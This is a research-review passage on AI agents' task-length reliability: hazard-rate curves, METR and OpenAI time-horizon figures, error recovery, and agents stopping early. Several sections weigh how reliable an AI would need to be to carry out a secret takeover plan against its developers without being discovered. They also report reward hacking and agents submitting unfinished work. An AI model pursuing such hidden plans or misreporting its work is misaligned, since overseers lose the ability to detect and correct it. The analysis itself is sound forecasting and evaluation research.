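The model has some support outside METR's tasks. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, examined 3,840 AI attempts at 50 problems from a website of computational mathematics puzzles. When they grouped the problems by how long the fastest people took, an exponential curve fitted the results moderately well, with a median R² of 0.92 across the 22 best-covered configurations. However, grouping hides important differences between individual problems. The median failed attempt used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median successful one, so giving up early was probably not the main cause of failure.

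The model fit people less well. In METR's data, human testers succeeded on about half of the tasks that were an hour and a half long. With a constant hazard rate, they should have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, or that the data might combine testers of very different ability.

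### A chance of failure that falls

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a slightly more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

P(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k = 1, the hazard rate is constant. If k is above 1, the hazard rate rises during the task, as it does for a part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models. Each time the amount of work completed doubles, the hazard rate drops by 24% at k = 0.6 and by 35% at k = 0.37.

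This changed Ord's mind because k came out significantly below 1 for every model, as he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a formula with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler one it contains. He put the typical value of k for AI agents at about 0.6 and noted that it had hardly changed over the years. Newer models had a lower hazard rate at every point in a task, but the rate did not fall any faster as the task went on.

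The value of k makes a large difference far from the half-life. The table shows three workers, each with a half-life of 8 hours.

| | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 0.6 (AI agents) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| Success on an 8-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 3% | 16% | 28% |
| Success on a 167-hour task (a working month) | 1 in 1.9 million | 1.4% | 12% |
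| Longest task completed with 99% success | 7 minutes | 25 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

For the 40-hour task, t/h is 5. With k = 1, the chance of success is 2^(−5), or 3%. With k = 0.6, 5^0.6 is about 2.63, so the chance is 2^(−2.63), or 16%. The ratio between the two grows with task length. A month-long project is practically impossible with k = 1 but succeeds about one time in 70 with k = 0.6. Someone who dismisses long plans because errors multiply is assuming that k is close to 1.

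A low k means more failures on short tasks. Half of all 8-hour tasks still end in failure, so if the hazard rate falls over time, more of those failures have to come early. For skilled professionals, the Weibull curve implies 99% reliability only on tasks of up to a third of a second. No one believes that, so the curve must be wrong for people on very short tasks, and it may be wrong for AI agents too.

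### Why the 99% figure is so uncertain

METR fits the log-logistic curve given earlier, 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), with the steepness now written as β to distinguish it from the Weibull k. Hamilton found that this curve fits METR's data only slightly better than the Weibull does. Yet Ord reported that the longest task an agent can complete with 99% success is one-twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on the log-logistic.

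An agent with a half-life of 8 hours and k = 0.6 shows how both can be true. A log-logistic curve with β = 0.83 has the same height and slope at 8 hours as this agent's Weibull curve. The Weibull curve predicts 82% success on a 1-hour task and 26% on a 24-hour task, while the log-logistic predicts 85% and 29%. METR could hardly detect such small differences with only about 230 tasks, spread over lengths from a second to more than 20 hours. On very short tasks, however, the chance of failure shrinks in proportion to t^0.6 on the Weibull curve and t^0.83 on the log-logistic. The 99% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time, is therefore 25 seconds on the Weibull curve and nearly 2 minutes on the log-logistic. These curves were matched at a single point, and curves fitted separately to all the data can disagree by more.

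Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance, but he mainly concluded that nobody knows the 99% horizon. METR does not report one. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

Failures on easy tasks also distort the other end of the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an experiment that counted every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. This lowered the model's 50% time horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve no longer had to slope gently to allow for those failures. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. METR also tested how well about a dozen ways of fitting the curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The Weibull and most of the logistic versions did about equally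 well, so better curve-fitting on the same tasks is unlikely to settle the dispute.

The argument for one long secret plan needs precise estimates of reliability at high success rates, where the uncertainty is greatest. If a single slip can expose the plan, each part must succeed at least 99% of the time. An agent that meets that standard for 7 minutes is much better able to carry out such a plan than one that meets it for 25 seconds, yet both could have the same 50% time horizon.

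### Does the hazard really fall?

A falling hazard rate could mean that agents become steadier as they work through a task, but it could also come from pooling tasks of different difficulty. For example, half of all tasks might be easy hour for hour, with a half-life of 40 hours, and half might be hard, with a half-life of 2 hours. Suppose also that the hazard rate is constant on every task. A researcher who pools the results and plots success against length will find that 27% of attempts fail within the first two hours, 19% of the survivors fail in the next two, then 13%, then 9%. The apparent hazard rate falls because attempts at the hard tasks tend to fail first, leaving mostly easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

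Tasks of similar length certainly differ in how difficult they are for a given model. If METR's GPT-5 agent had been equally likely to succeed or fail on every run of a two-hour task, all six runs would have had the same outcome only one time in 32, but they did on about two-thirds of the tasks. Across METR's data, Fithian and Nguyen found that repeated runs of the same model on the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent and only task length mattered. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) allowed tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. His estimate of the 80% time horizon changed by about a factor of ten depending on whether it was for a task of typical difficulty or an average over all tasks.

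Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that in a standard model of mixed difficulty, a fitted k of 0.6 implies only that the true k within each task is 0.6 or higher. The hazard rate on individual tasks could be falling, constant or rising and still produce the same success curve. Hamilton's result therefore accurately describes how success varies between short and long tasks, but it is not evidence that agents become more reliable as they work.

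Repeated runs can narrow this down. If the hazard rate on each task is constant, two separate runs of a task should both succeed exactly as often as one run succeeds on tasks twice as long. If pairs of runs do better than that, the hazard rate rises within tasks, and if they do worse, it falls. Zhao applied this test to METR's two data releases and found no clear sign of a falling rate in any of the main analyses. There were signs of a rising rate for all five of the strongest models in the older release and nine of the ten strongest in the newer one. But none of the ten showed this when Zhao kept only the newer release's tasks that human testers had timed.

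The test also assumes that the first part of a long task is no harder than the same steps would be on their own. Zhao checked this with chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those steps were the whole task, but in only 573 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, got its first 48 steps right about 32 percentage points less often when the task grew to 96 steps. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B.

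If agents' tasks behave like this, longer tasks are harder from the start, and the pairs-of-runs test will make the hazard rate appear to rise faster than it does. Zhao's chains were artificial and the models small, so the size of the effect on real projects is unknown. It is well established that tasks vary in difficulty, but not yet whether the hazard rate rises or falls within a task.

A forecast of "16% success on 40-hour tasks" may mean that the agent nearly always completes about one in six of these projects and nearly always fails at most of the others, rather than having a one-in-six chance at each. In that case, a dangerous project's length would offer little protection if the project were one the agent could complete.

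### Do agents notice and undo their mistakes?

Recovery from mistakes is the more hopeful explanation of a falling hazard rate, but it requires the agent to get better at avoiding or repairing mistakes as the task goes on. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on a share e of its steps and repairs a share r of those mistakes. Its chance of a lasting mistake at each step is e × (1 − r). With a 2% error rate and no repairs, it has an even chance of completing 34 steps. If it repairs 55% of its mistakes, it has an even chance of completing 76. Repair more than doubles the half-life, but the hazard rate is still constant because e and r stay the same throughout the task.

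In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence. They examined 1,259 records of agents using desktop software and websites and identified 1,403 errors. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one. In one case, an agent looking up flights clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed the airport code there. It noticed the mistake at the next step and, three steps later, reopened the airline's site to resume the search.

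Agents recovered from 55% of errors in desktop tasks and 33% in web tasks. Recovery took a median of two steps on the desktop and three on the web, though one took 78. Agents typically noticed a mistake within about one step and took longer to fix it. Some of this pattern may again come from a mixture of easy and hard mistakes, since the easy ones get fixed first and the harder ones remain.

Newer models recovered from errors more often. On tasks where all the desktop models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64% of them and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 44%. This fits Ord's observation that progress has lowered the hazard rate throughout a task without changing k, because better recovery at every step would have that effect.

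Duan and colleagues also found a hint that agents improve within a task. After an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type but only 48% of errors of other types. An agent that has recovered from using the wrong text box may know what to do the next time, which could make the hazard rate fall during the task. But the difference could also arise because an error that an agent has fixed once is probably of a type that is easy to fix.

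Repairing only some errors seems to help agents little. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 21% of those in which they repaired none, and 18% of those in which they repaired only some. These are correlations, and easier tasks probably make both repair and success more likely. Still, the figures fit the simple formula's assumption that a single lasting mistake often ruins a task.

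Weaker systems recover much less. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B repaired about 19% of its erroneous steps in tests of conversation and tool use, and corrected every error in only 14% of the runs that contained one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) looked at 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The faults usually entered early, mostly as bad decisions or invented facts about the state of the work. In most of the runs, the record already contained evidence that could have stopped the failure, but no agent used it. An agent detected the problem in a third of the runs, but this never led to its removal. Since the sample excludes runs that an agent rescued, it can't show how often detection works, but it does show that noticing a fault and removing it are separate abilities.

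### Where the simple formula breaks down

The formula p^n assumes that steps are independent, that every step is necessary, and that mistakes are never corrected. Agents violate all three assumptions, and some violations make the actual success rate higher than the formula predicts while others make it lower.

Multiplying success rates sometimes works. Holmes and Schmitt cite a benchmark of mathematics problems that each combine several skills. Models' success rates on these problems were close to the product of their success rates on the separate skills. But if mistakes cluster, the formula underestimates success on long tasks. An agent may get nearly every step wrong on projects it misunderstands and nearly every step right on the rest. It would complete far more long tasks than an agent with the same average accuracy per step whose mistakes fall at random.

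The formula is too optimistic if the steps get harder in a longer task, as they did in Zhao's arithmetic chains. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, describes web agents that succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history of interaction, even though the information they needed was still available. The paper concludes that being able to do the parts of a task does not reliably lead to success on the whole task.

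Agents also fail on long tasks in ways they rarely do on short ones. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by agents built on GPT-5 variants and Claude models. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or joining separate tasks. As tasks grew, a larger share of the failures came from bad planning and from forgetting earlier constraints. Testing single steps would miss these failures, because a one-step task requires no plan and has no earlier constraints to forget. Estimating p from short tasks and raising it to a high power can therefore overstate an agent's chance of success, even if every measurement is accurate.

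It is also hard to decide which steps to count. Wang and colleagues define a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it. By their count, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight. If an agent takes 50, the task is still eight steps long, and most of the 42 wasted actions could have gone wrong without affecting the purchase. The n in the formula should include only the steps that affect the outcome. Some errors, however, can't be fixed by any later step. In one of their examples, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before the transfer had finished.

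Whether an agent can correct its mistakes depends on its surroundings as well as its abilities. A coding agent can rerun the tests, restore yesterday's version or ask for help. A system working in secret against its developers may be just as good at noticing its own mistakes, but it cannot undo an investigator's discovery of a suspicious login. The assumption that errors are never corrected is therefore closer to the truth for such a plan than for ordinary work, and success rates measured on ordinary work would overstate the plan's chances.

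## How long a task AI agents can finish in late 2026

In the third week of November 2026, METR and OpenAI each published new figures on how much work agents can complete. METR tested agents on prepared tasks and found that the best could do about a week of human work. OpenAI examined jobs its own researchers had given to agents, and found that the agents completed fewer than half of those that would take a person two to four hours. Both measured reliability, but most of the risk arguments depend on reliability in real work, where the figures are much lower.

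### How METR tests an agent

Until the November update, METR fitted its logistic curves to agents' results on 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the answer. Typically about four people attempt a task, and they have about five years' experience on average but know nothing about the project beforehand. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time, so METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

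Before the main test, METR's staff try the model on a small practice set, choose a harness that suits it and fix failures caused by the set-up. They then run it on the full set and check that it had enough tokens to finish. They look for reward hacking, such as an agent tampering with the program that scores it. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff search for others by hand, and several reviewers decide which scores to change. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

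Many of the tasks are similar, so METR gives a task less weight if it belongs to a large family. Nine similar tasks count as much as three unrelated ones. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly draws random samples of the tasks and refits the curve. It put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate for its successor, Opus 4.6, as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Too few tasks were hard enough to show the newer model's limits. By May 2026, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

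### The November 2026 results

Kinniment and colleagues extended the range by adding much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that pace continued from 40 hours, agents would reach tasks that take a person a working month after about 7 months, and a working year after about 20.

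Progress in 2026 was faster than at least one well-informed forecaster expected. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half of her central forecast within weeks, and the November result is near the top of her range.

The task lengths are much shorter at 80% success. The figures for GPT-5 and o3 in this table are METR's, as reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

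| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| o3 | 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours | A little over 1 hour | Roughly 10 |

If the working-week estimate is a 50% time horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, ratios of 5 to 10 between the 50% and 80% horizons would put the best models' 80% horizon at about four to eight hours. This estimate extrapolates from older models, and the ratio for Opus 4.6 depends heavily on its failures on very short tasks. But it is a better guide than the headline figure to how long a task someone could hand over and reasonably expect to get back finished.

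Agents did worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff scored the designs by whether they could use them in their research. The staff considered none of them useful. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came closest, rated "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America connects the weakness to training by reinforcement learning, which works well where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply to decisions such as choosing a research direction, which may take months to evaluate.

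METR has too few judgment tasks to predict how fast models will improve at them. These tasks matter more than the rest of the set to the argument that AI research could soon run without people, because choosing what to study is among the last jobs that people would hand over. More persistence would not necessarily help, since an agent could spend a week working on a bad test design.

### How accurate are the time horizons?

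The doubling time is more certain than the length of task agents can finish at any given date. If METR had overestimated every human timing by a factor of two, every model's time horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human timings. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the time horizons changed much more. An error as large as the typical difference between one tester and another would change them by a factor of 2.3, turning 40 hours into 17 or 92.

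METR's exclusion of failed human attempts has a smaller effect. METR averages only the successful attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But a person who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish. When ErnestScribbler took the failed attempts into account, the time horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

Errors that grow with task length would be more serious, because they would change the doubling time as well. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled testers, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and progress would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this and asked METR for it.

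Many long tasks have no human timings. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the 228 tasks and used expert estimates instead. Timings were scarcest for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, only 5 of its 31 longest tasks had timings from people who had done them. Faisal reports that the human times in the new set are mostly estimates too. In a note for METR on the method's limitations, one of the original paper's co-authors relayed a colleague's warning that systematic errors in such estimates could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025. The same concern applies to the 3.6-month doubling time. Time horizons have very likely grown exponentially since 2019, but it is much less certain that they are now doubling twice as fast as in the original seven-month trend.

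The shape of the fitted curve matters less for current models. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Fithian and Drew Nguyen replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and tested both on families of tasks left out of the fit. The spline did better on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from older models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, a range where longer tasks are barely harder. For the strongest models, the two methods gave almost the same curve.

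The tasks in their analysis took people up to about 30 hours, and there is no particular reason for difficulty to keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If month-long tasks are barely harder than week-long ones, time horizons could grow sharply after a small improvement in the models. If they are much harder, time horizons could stall while the models keep getting better. The *AI 2027* forecast depends on an assumption about this, and the METR note points out that changing it can move the forecast date for a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

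The 80% figures need extra caution because METR doesn't estimate them separately, so results at one end of the curve affect the other, as happened with Opus 4.6. A model that improves on tasks far beyond its 50% time horizon can get a shorter 80% time horizon, even if it does as well on short tasks as before.

Time horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR found similar figures for mathematics and software, but figures 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that require viewing and clicking on a computer screen, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. An agent's ability to finish a working week of software engineering is therefore little evidence of how long a task it could finish in a factory or an office.

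### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which uses data from ordinary work at the company, reports that agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce new models, but only 25% of jobs involving code that serves finished models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the difficult jobs as complex inference coding, where inference means running a model after its training.

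*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) describes how the company obtains such figures. An AI agent classifies the outcome of each session, and analysts group the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. The analysts leave out sessions with uncertain outcomes. If the November figures also leave out such sessions, they may be too high, because a researcher who abandons a poor result without saying so may leave no clear record of failure. For example, if a fifth of all sessions had uncertain outcomes and all of those were failures, the 46% success rate would fall to 37%.

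In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two statements are compatible because the intern works under human direction, but an agent that needs direction cannot by itself remove the limit that human involvement puts on research speed.

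OpenAI also warned that the mix of delegated work is changing. Researchers increasingly give agents longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate if the agents stayed the same. But they also use agents more for monitoring and technical help, which could raise it. For example, if agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring jobs and 30% of everything else, an increase in monitoring from 10% to 30% of the work would raise the overall rate from 35% to 45% without any improvement in the agents. The doubling from 23% to 46% is therefore only a rough guide to how much more capable they became.

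*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also tested six models on tasks that arose in the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of the six, including the two that score highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work. He used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Forecasters can use a model's ECI score to estimate the time horizon it would have on METR's tasks. Naam compared these estimates with 80% time horizons that he derived from OpenAI's report and from Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model.

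| At 80% success | Compared with OpenAI's internal figure | Compared with Google's internal figure |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the company's own model, from its ECI score | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times as long | 114 times as long |
| Estimate for the leading models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |

The last row implies internal figures of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Faisal also gives 9 minutes for Google, but an "adjusted" 16 minutes for OpenAI. This difference matters little compared with a 33-fold gap. With either figure, the estimates for the companies' own models are between six and nine hours, which roughly matches the four to eight hours suggested by METR's November results. The 26.7-hour estimate looks too high by the same comparison, so the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are more believable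 than the 133-fold and 177-fold ones.

OpenAI's published success rate of 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks can be used as a rough check on the internal figure. The middle of that range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 2.8 hours. A logistic curve that passes through 46% at 2.8 hours and 80% at 16 minutes has a 50% time horizon of about 2.2 hours, roughly eight times the 80% horizon. If the 80% horizon is 12 minutes instead, the ratio is about eleven. Both ratios are high but close to what METR found for Opus 4.6, so Naam's figure is plausible. The calculation also suggests that the gap is smaller at 50% success, since a working week is about 18 times as long as 2.2 hours.

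Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. But the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46% over seven months. Under the logistic formula, this means that the 50% time horizon grew about threefold if k is 1, or fivefold if k is 0.65, the value implied by the 16-minute figure. That is a doubling every three to five months, close to METR's pace. The two findings can both be right if agents improved at tasks lasting several hours but kept failing at about the same share of short ones. The change in what researchers delegate could also account for some of the difference.

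One objection Naam lists is that ECI may be the wrong measure. It combines tests of many abilities, so a model that improves at mathematics can gain points without getting better at long software tasks. This weakens estimates for particular models, but METR's direct measurements in November would still leave a large gap.

Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released comparable data, and that it made METR redact the most compelling evidence from a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Newsroom America, that study suggested the speed-up might be about twofold. Anthropic could well have a lead, but the testers did not consider its models' work good enough in either Hong's test (Fable 5.2) or METR's judgment tasks (Opus 5.5). A lead large enough to close a 33-fold gap therefore seems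 unlikely.

The most serious objection on Naam's list is that researchers sometimes ask for things that cannot be done, such as making an experiment work when its underlying idea is wrong. If a tenth of requests are impossible, an agent needs to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. That doubles the odds of success it needs, from 4:1 to 8:1, and on a logistic curve it shortens the 80% time horizon by a factor of 2^(1/k). The time horizon falls by half if k is 1 and by about two thirds if k is 0.65. Impossible requests could also explain why the 80% figure grew slowly, because they limit success in a way that better models cannot fix. But they would have to be very common to explain the whole gap. If they made up a fifth of requests, no agent could reach 80% at any task length above zero.

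Part of the gap may come from different ways of measuring task length. METR's testers are new to each project, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. If a job takes an insider one hour and a newcomer three, the same agent would get a time horizon three times longer on METR's scale. That alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to 11-fold, assuming OpenAI's estimates refer to people who know the project.

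The rest probably reflects real differences between tests and work. METR's tasks are self-contained and scored by a program, and developers train models on large numbers of tasks like that. Performance dropped substantially when METR had people judge an agent's output as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Code can pass every test and still be unusable because it is badly documented or doesn't fit the rest of the project. The lower figures from real work are therefore better evidence for judging the argument that AI will soon do research without people. METR's figures may be more accurate for a takeover plan that consists largely of breaking into computers, since a program can often check whether an attack has worked.

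### Why the figures reveal little about persistence

An agent's success rate limits how often it can have failed by giving up, but doesn't show how often it did. If an agent completes half of its week-long tasks, it can have failed this way on at most the other half. OpenAI's agents failed to complete 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, and quitting could account for nearly all of those failures or hardly any. The record of interventions doesn't show which, because a researcher might have stepped in to tell an agent to carry on or to supply a fact it couldn't have found by persisting.

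A training run can last for weeks and has to be watched throughout, but a harness can start an agent every ten minutes to check the latest measurements. The agent then only has to be reliable on a short task that it repeats many times, so the 79% success rate on monitoring is weaker evidence of sustained diligence than it seems.

Total running time is no better a measure of how long a task agents can finish. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation, but many of them ran in parallel, and the total counts time stuck in a loop the same as time spent making progress.

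The figures are even less informative about goal stability. If an agent fails one of METR's tests because it drifted to another aim, the failure is scored the same as one caused by a programming error. Agents also work much faster than people, so one that finishes a week of human work may have had to keep to its aim for only a day or so. A plan that depends on waiting for money to arrive or for people to become less watchful would take months however fast the agent worked, and a time horizon of a working week is no evidence that the agent would still be pursuing the plan at the end.

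## Stopping early and reporting unfinished work as done

Researchers can only tell how often agents fail by giving up if they record how each failed run ended and how much of the work and the agent's allowance was left. Two groups did this in 2026. Most failing agents stopped on their own in one test, but most ran out of time in the other.

### Quitting with most of the allowance left

In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) built 1,050 office-style tasks in seven simulated businesses, such as reconciling invoices, arranging passengers' journeys and scheduling factory orders. Each task combines many small, interdependent jobs, and the researchers lengthened tasks by adding jobs linked to earlier ones. They first had a simple rule-based program complete every task to prove that each was possible. A task's workload is the total number of tokens in that program's tool calls and their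 results. Workloads ranged from about 64,000 tokens (64K) to about a million (1M).

The same program determined how many tool calls the agent could make. If the program made R calls, A of which carried out business operations rather than looking something up, the agent's limit was R + A/2. This gave the agent as many calls as a known solution needed, plus a margin for mistakes. The agent could end the task at any point, finished or not, but its instructions told it to state accurately what remained. When it chose to end the task, the harness prompted it to confirm.

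Five models attempted 210 tasks at each of five workloads. A model succeeded at a task only if it did every job correctly and met final requirements such as publishing the results.

| Model | Success at 64K | Success at 1M | Jobs completed at 64K | Jobs completed at 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 90.0% | 52.4% | 95.5% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 26.2% | 88.9% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 82.9% | 22.9% | 94.3% | 48.9% |
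| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.6% | 8.1% | 92.3% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.4% | 1.9% | 80.9% | 34.1% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash declined the most as tasks grew. Among its failed runs that ended with a submitted answer, the median share of the allowance left unused rose from 18% on the smallest tasks to 96% on the largest, where the median run had completed only 1.2% of its jobs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 855 of its 1,050 tasks and submitted an answer in 746 of those runs. Together, the five models submitted an answer in 2,558 of 2,826 failed runs and used up their allowance in only 169.

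In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol had to revise 81 pages of technical documents, get them approved and publish them. It submitted its answer after completing 11 pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted calls. When the harness prompted it to confirm that it wanted to end the whole task, it submitted the answer again without doing any more work.

Neither a shortage of tool calls nor the limit on how much text the model can attend to at once explains these cases. The agents had plenty of tool calls left. To keep the record of their work within the text limit, the harness had the model summarise older material once the text reached 200,000 tokens, and the business records stayed available through the tools. The GPT-5.6 Sol run ended before the first summary. Gemini's typical failure on the largest tasks probably did too, since 4% of the allowance comes to about 60,000 tokens at most, if Gemini's calls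 were about as long as the rule-based program's.

A lack of skill is harder to rule out. In the smallest logistics tasks, Gemini completed about 15 of 16 bookings (96.7%). In the largest, it completed about one of 224 to 320 (0.4%), so it did less work when there was more to do. Each booking was also harder in the larger tasks, where routes had eight legs instead of four. But Grok 4.6, using the same harness, succeeded at 83% of these larger tasks, in one case completing all 256 bookings after 3,571 calls and 170 tool errors.

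Agents also gave up on individual jobs more often in larger tasks. On the smallest tasks, agents eventually fixed 89% of the jobs that had failed a check and never rechecked 5%. On the largest tasks, they fixed 74% and never rechecked 10%.

These figures measure persistence but don't show whether the agents were honest about stopping. An agent that completed 11 pages and reported that 70 remained would have followed its instructions on honesty. The results are also weak evidence about the best models, since three of the five tested are "Flash" models, which companies build to be fast and cheap, and OpenAI has stronger models than GPT-5.6 Sol.

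### The same model in another harness

Liu and colleagues reran 50 of the finance tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. They kept the same model, reasoning setting and allowance, but the success rate rose from 18% to 84%. The number of runs that ended with an unsuccessful answer fell from 38 to 8.

We can't tell from the experiment which change helped, because at least three things changed at once. In the original harness, the agent had to write each batch of calls in a fixed format and work through an interface organised around written procedures, while in Codex it called the business tools directly. Codex also summarises old material in its own way, and the model's responses came through a different provider.

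Finance was also the area where GPT-5.6 Sol had quit early least often. On the largest finance tasks, it had completed 86% of the jobs in the original harness, compared with 14% in logistics. Most of its finance failures came near the end, when it had to combine the results and publish them. The rerun is therefore good evidence that a different harness can help an agent finish the last part of a job, but weaker evidence that it would keep an agent from stopping at the beginning.

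Anyone who counts on agents quitting early as protection against long, dangerous projects is relying on a weakness that a change of harness might fix within weeks.

### Running out of time instead

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found much less quitting in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, first published in July. They tested 17 models on 46 command-line tasks, such as repairing a robot's mapping software, reproducing a published experiment or auditing a collection of images. Agents had 90 minutes per task. A program scored each part of the task between 0 and 1, and a run passed if the weighted average of these scores reached 0.95.

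The best model, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3% of the tasks, and the average across models was 6.4%. Most failures were partial. About 63% of all runs scored between 0.05 and 0.95, while 31% scored below 0.05.

The researchers classified 660 failed runs by how they ended. In 79%, time ran out while the agent was still working, and in 19%, the agent stopped early. Errors in the harness ended the rest. However, 782 attempts with 50 passes should leave 732 failures, so 72 are missing from the classification. Depending on how those ended, the agent stopped early in between 17% and 27% of all failures.

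Much of the difference from the business tasks may come from the type of limit. Liu and colleagues based theirs on the number of calls a successful solution needed, whereas a 90-minute time limit stops slow agents whether or not they were about to finish. It also stops agents that would have quit in the third hour. The timed-out runs were rarely close to success, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. More time would have helped some of them, but many would have needed much more.

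Agents that stopped early had finished very different amounts of the work. Kimi K2.6 had an average score of 0.11 when it stopped, and Kimi K2.7 Code averaged 0.51. In 14 runs, the agent stopped with a score of at least 0.75, apparently believing that it had finished. Li and colleagues call these "false finishes" and attribute them to weak checking. Half came from a single legal task, on which seven models stopped at scores between 0.80 and 0.87 with about 20 minutes left. Since seven models missed the same thing, the likely cause is a requirement that is hard to notice. Those agents failed on reliability rather than diligence, because they misjudged the state of the work.

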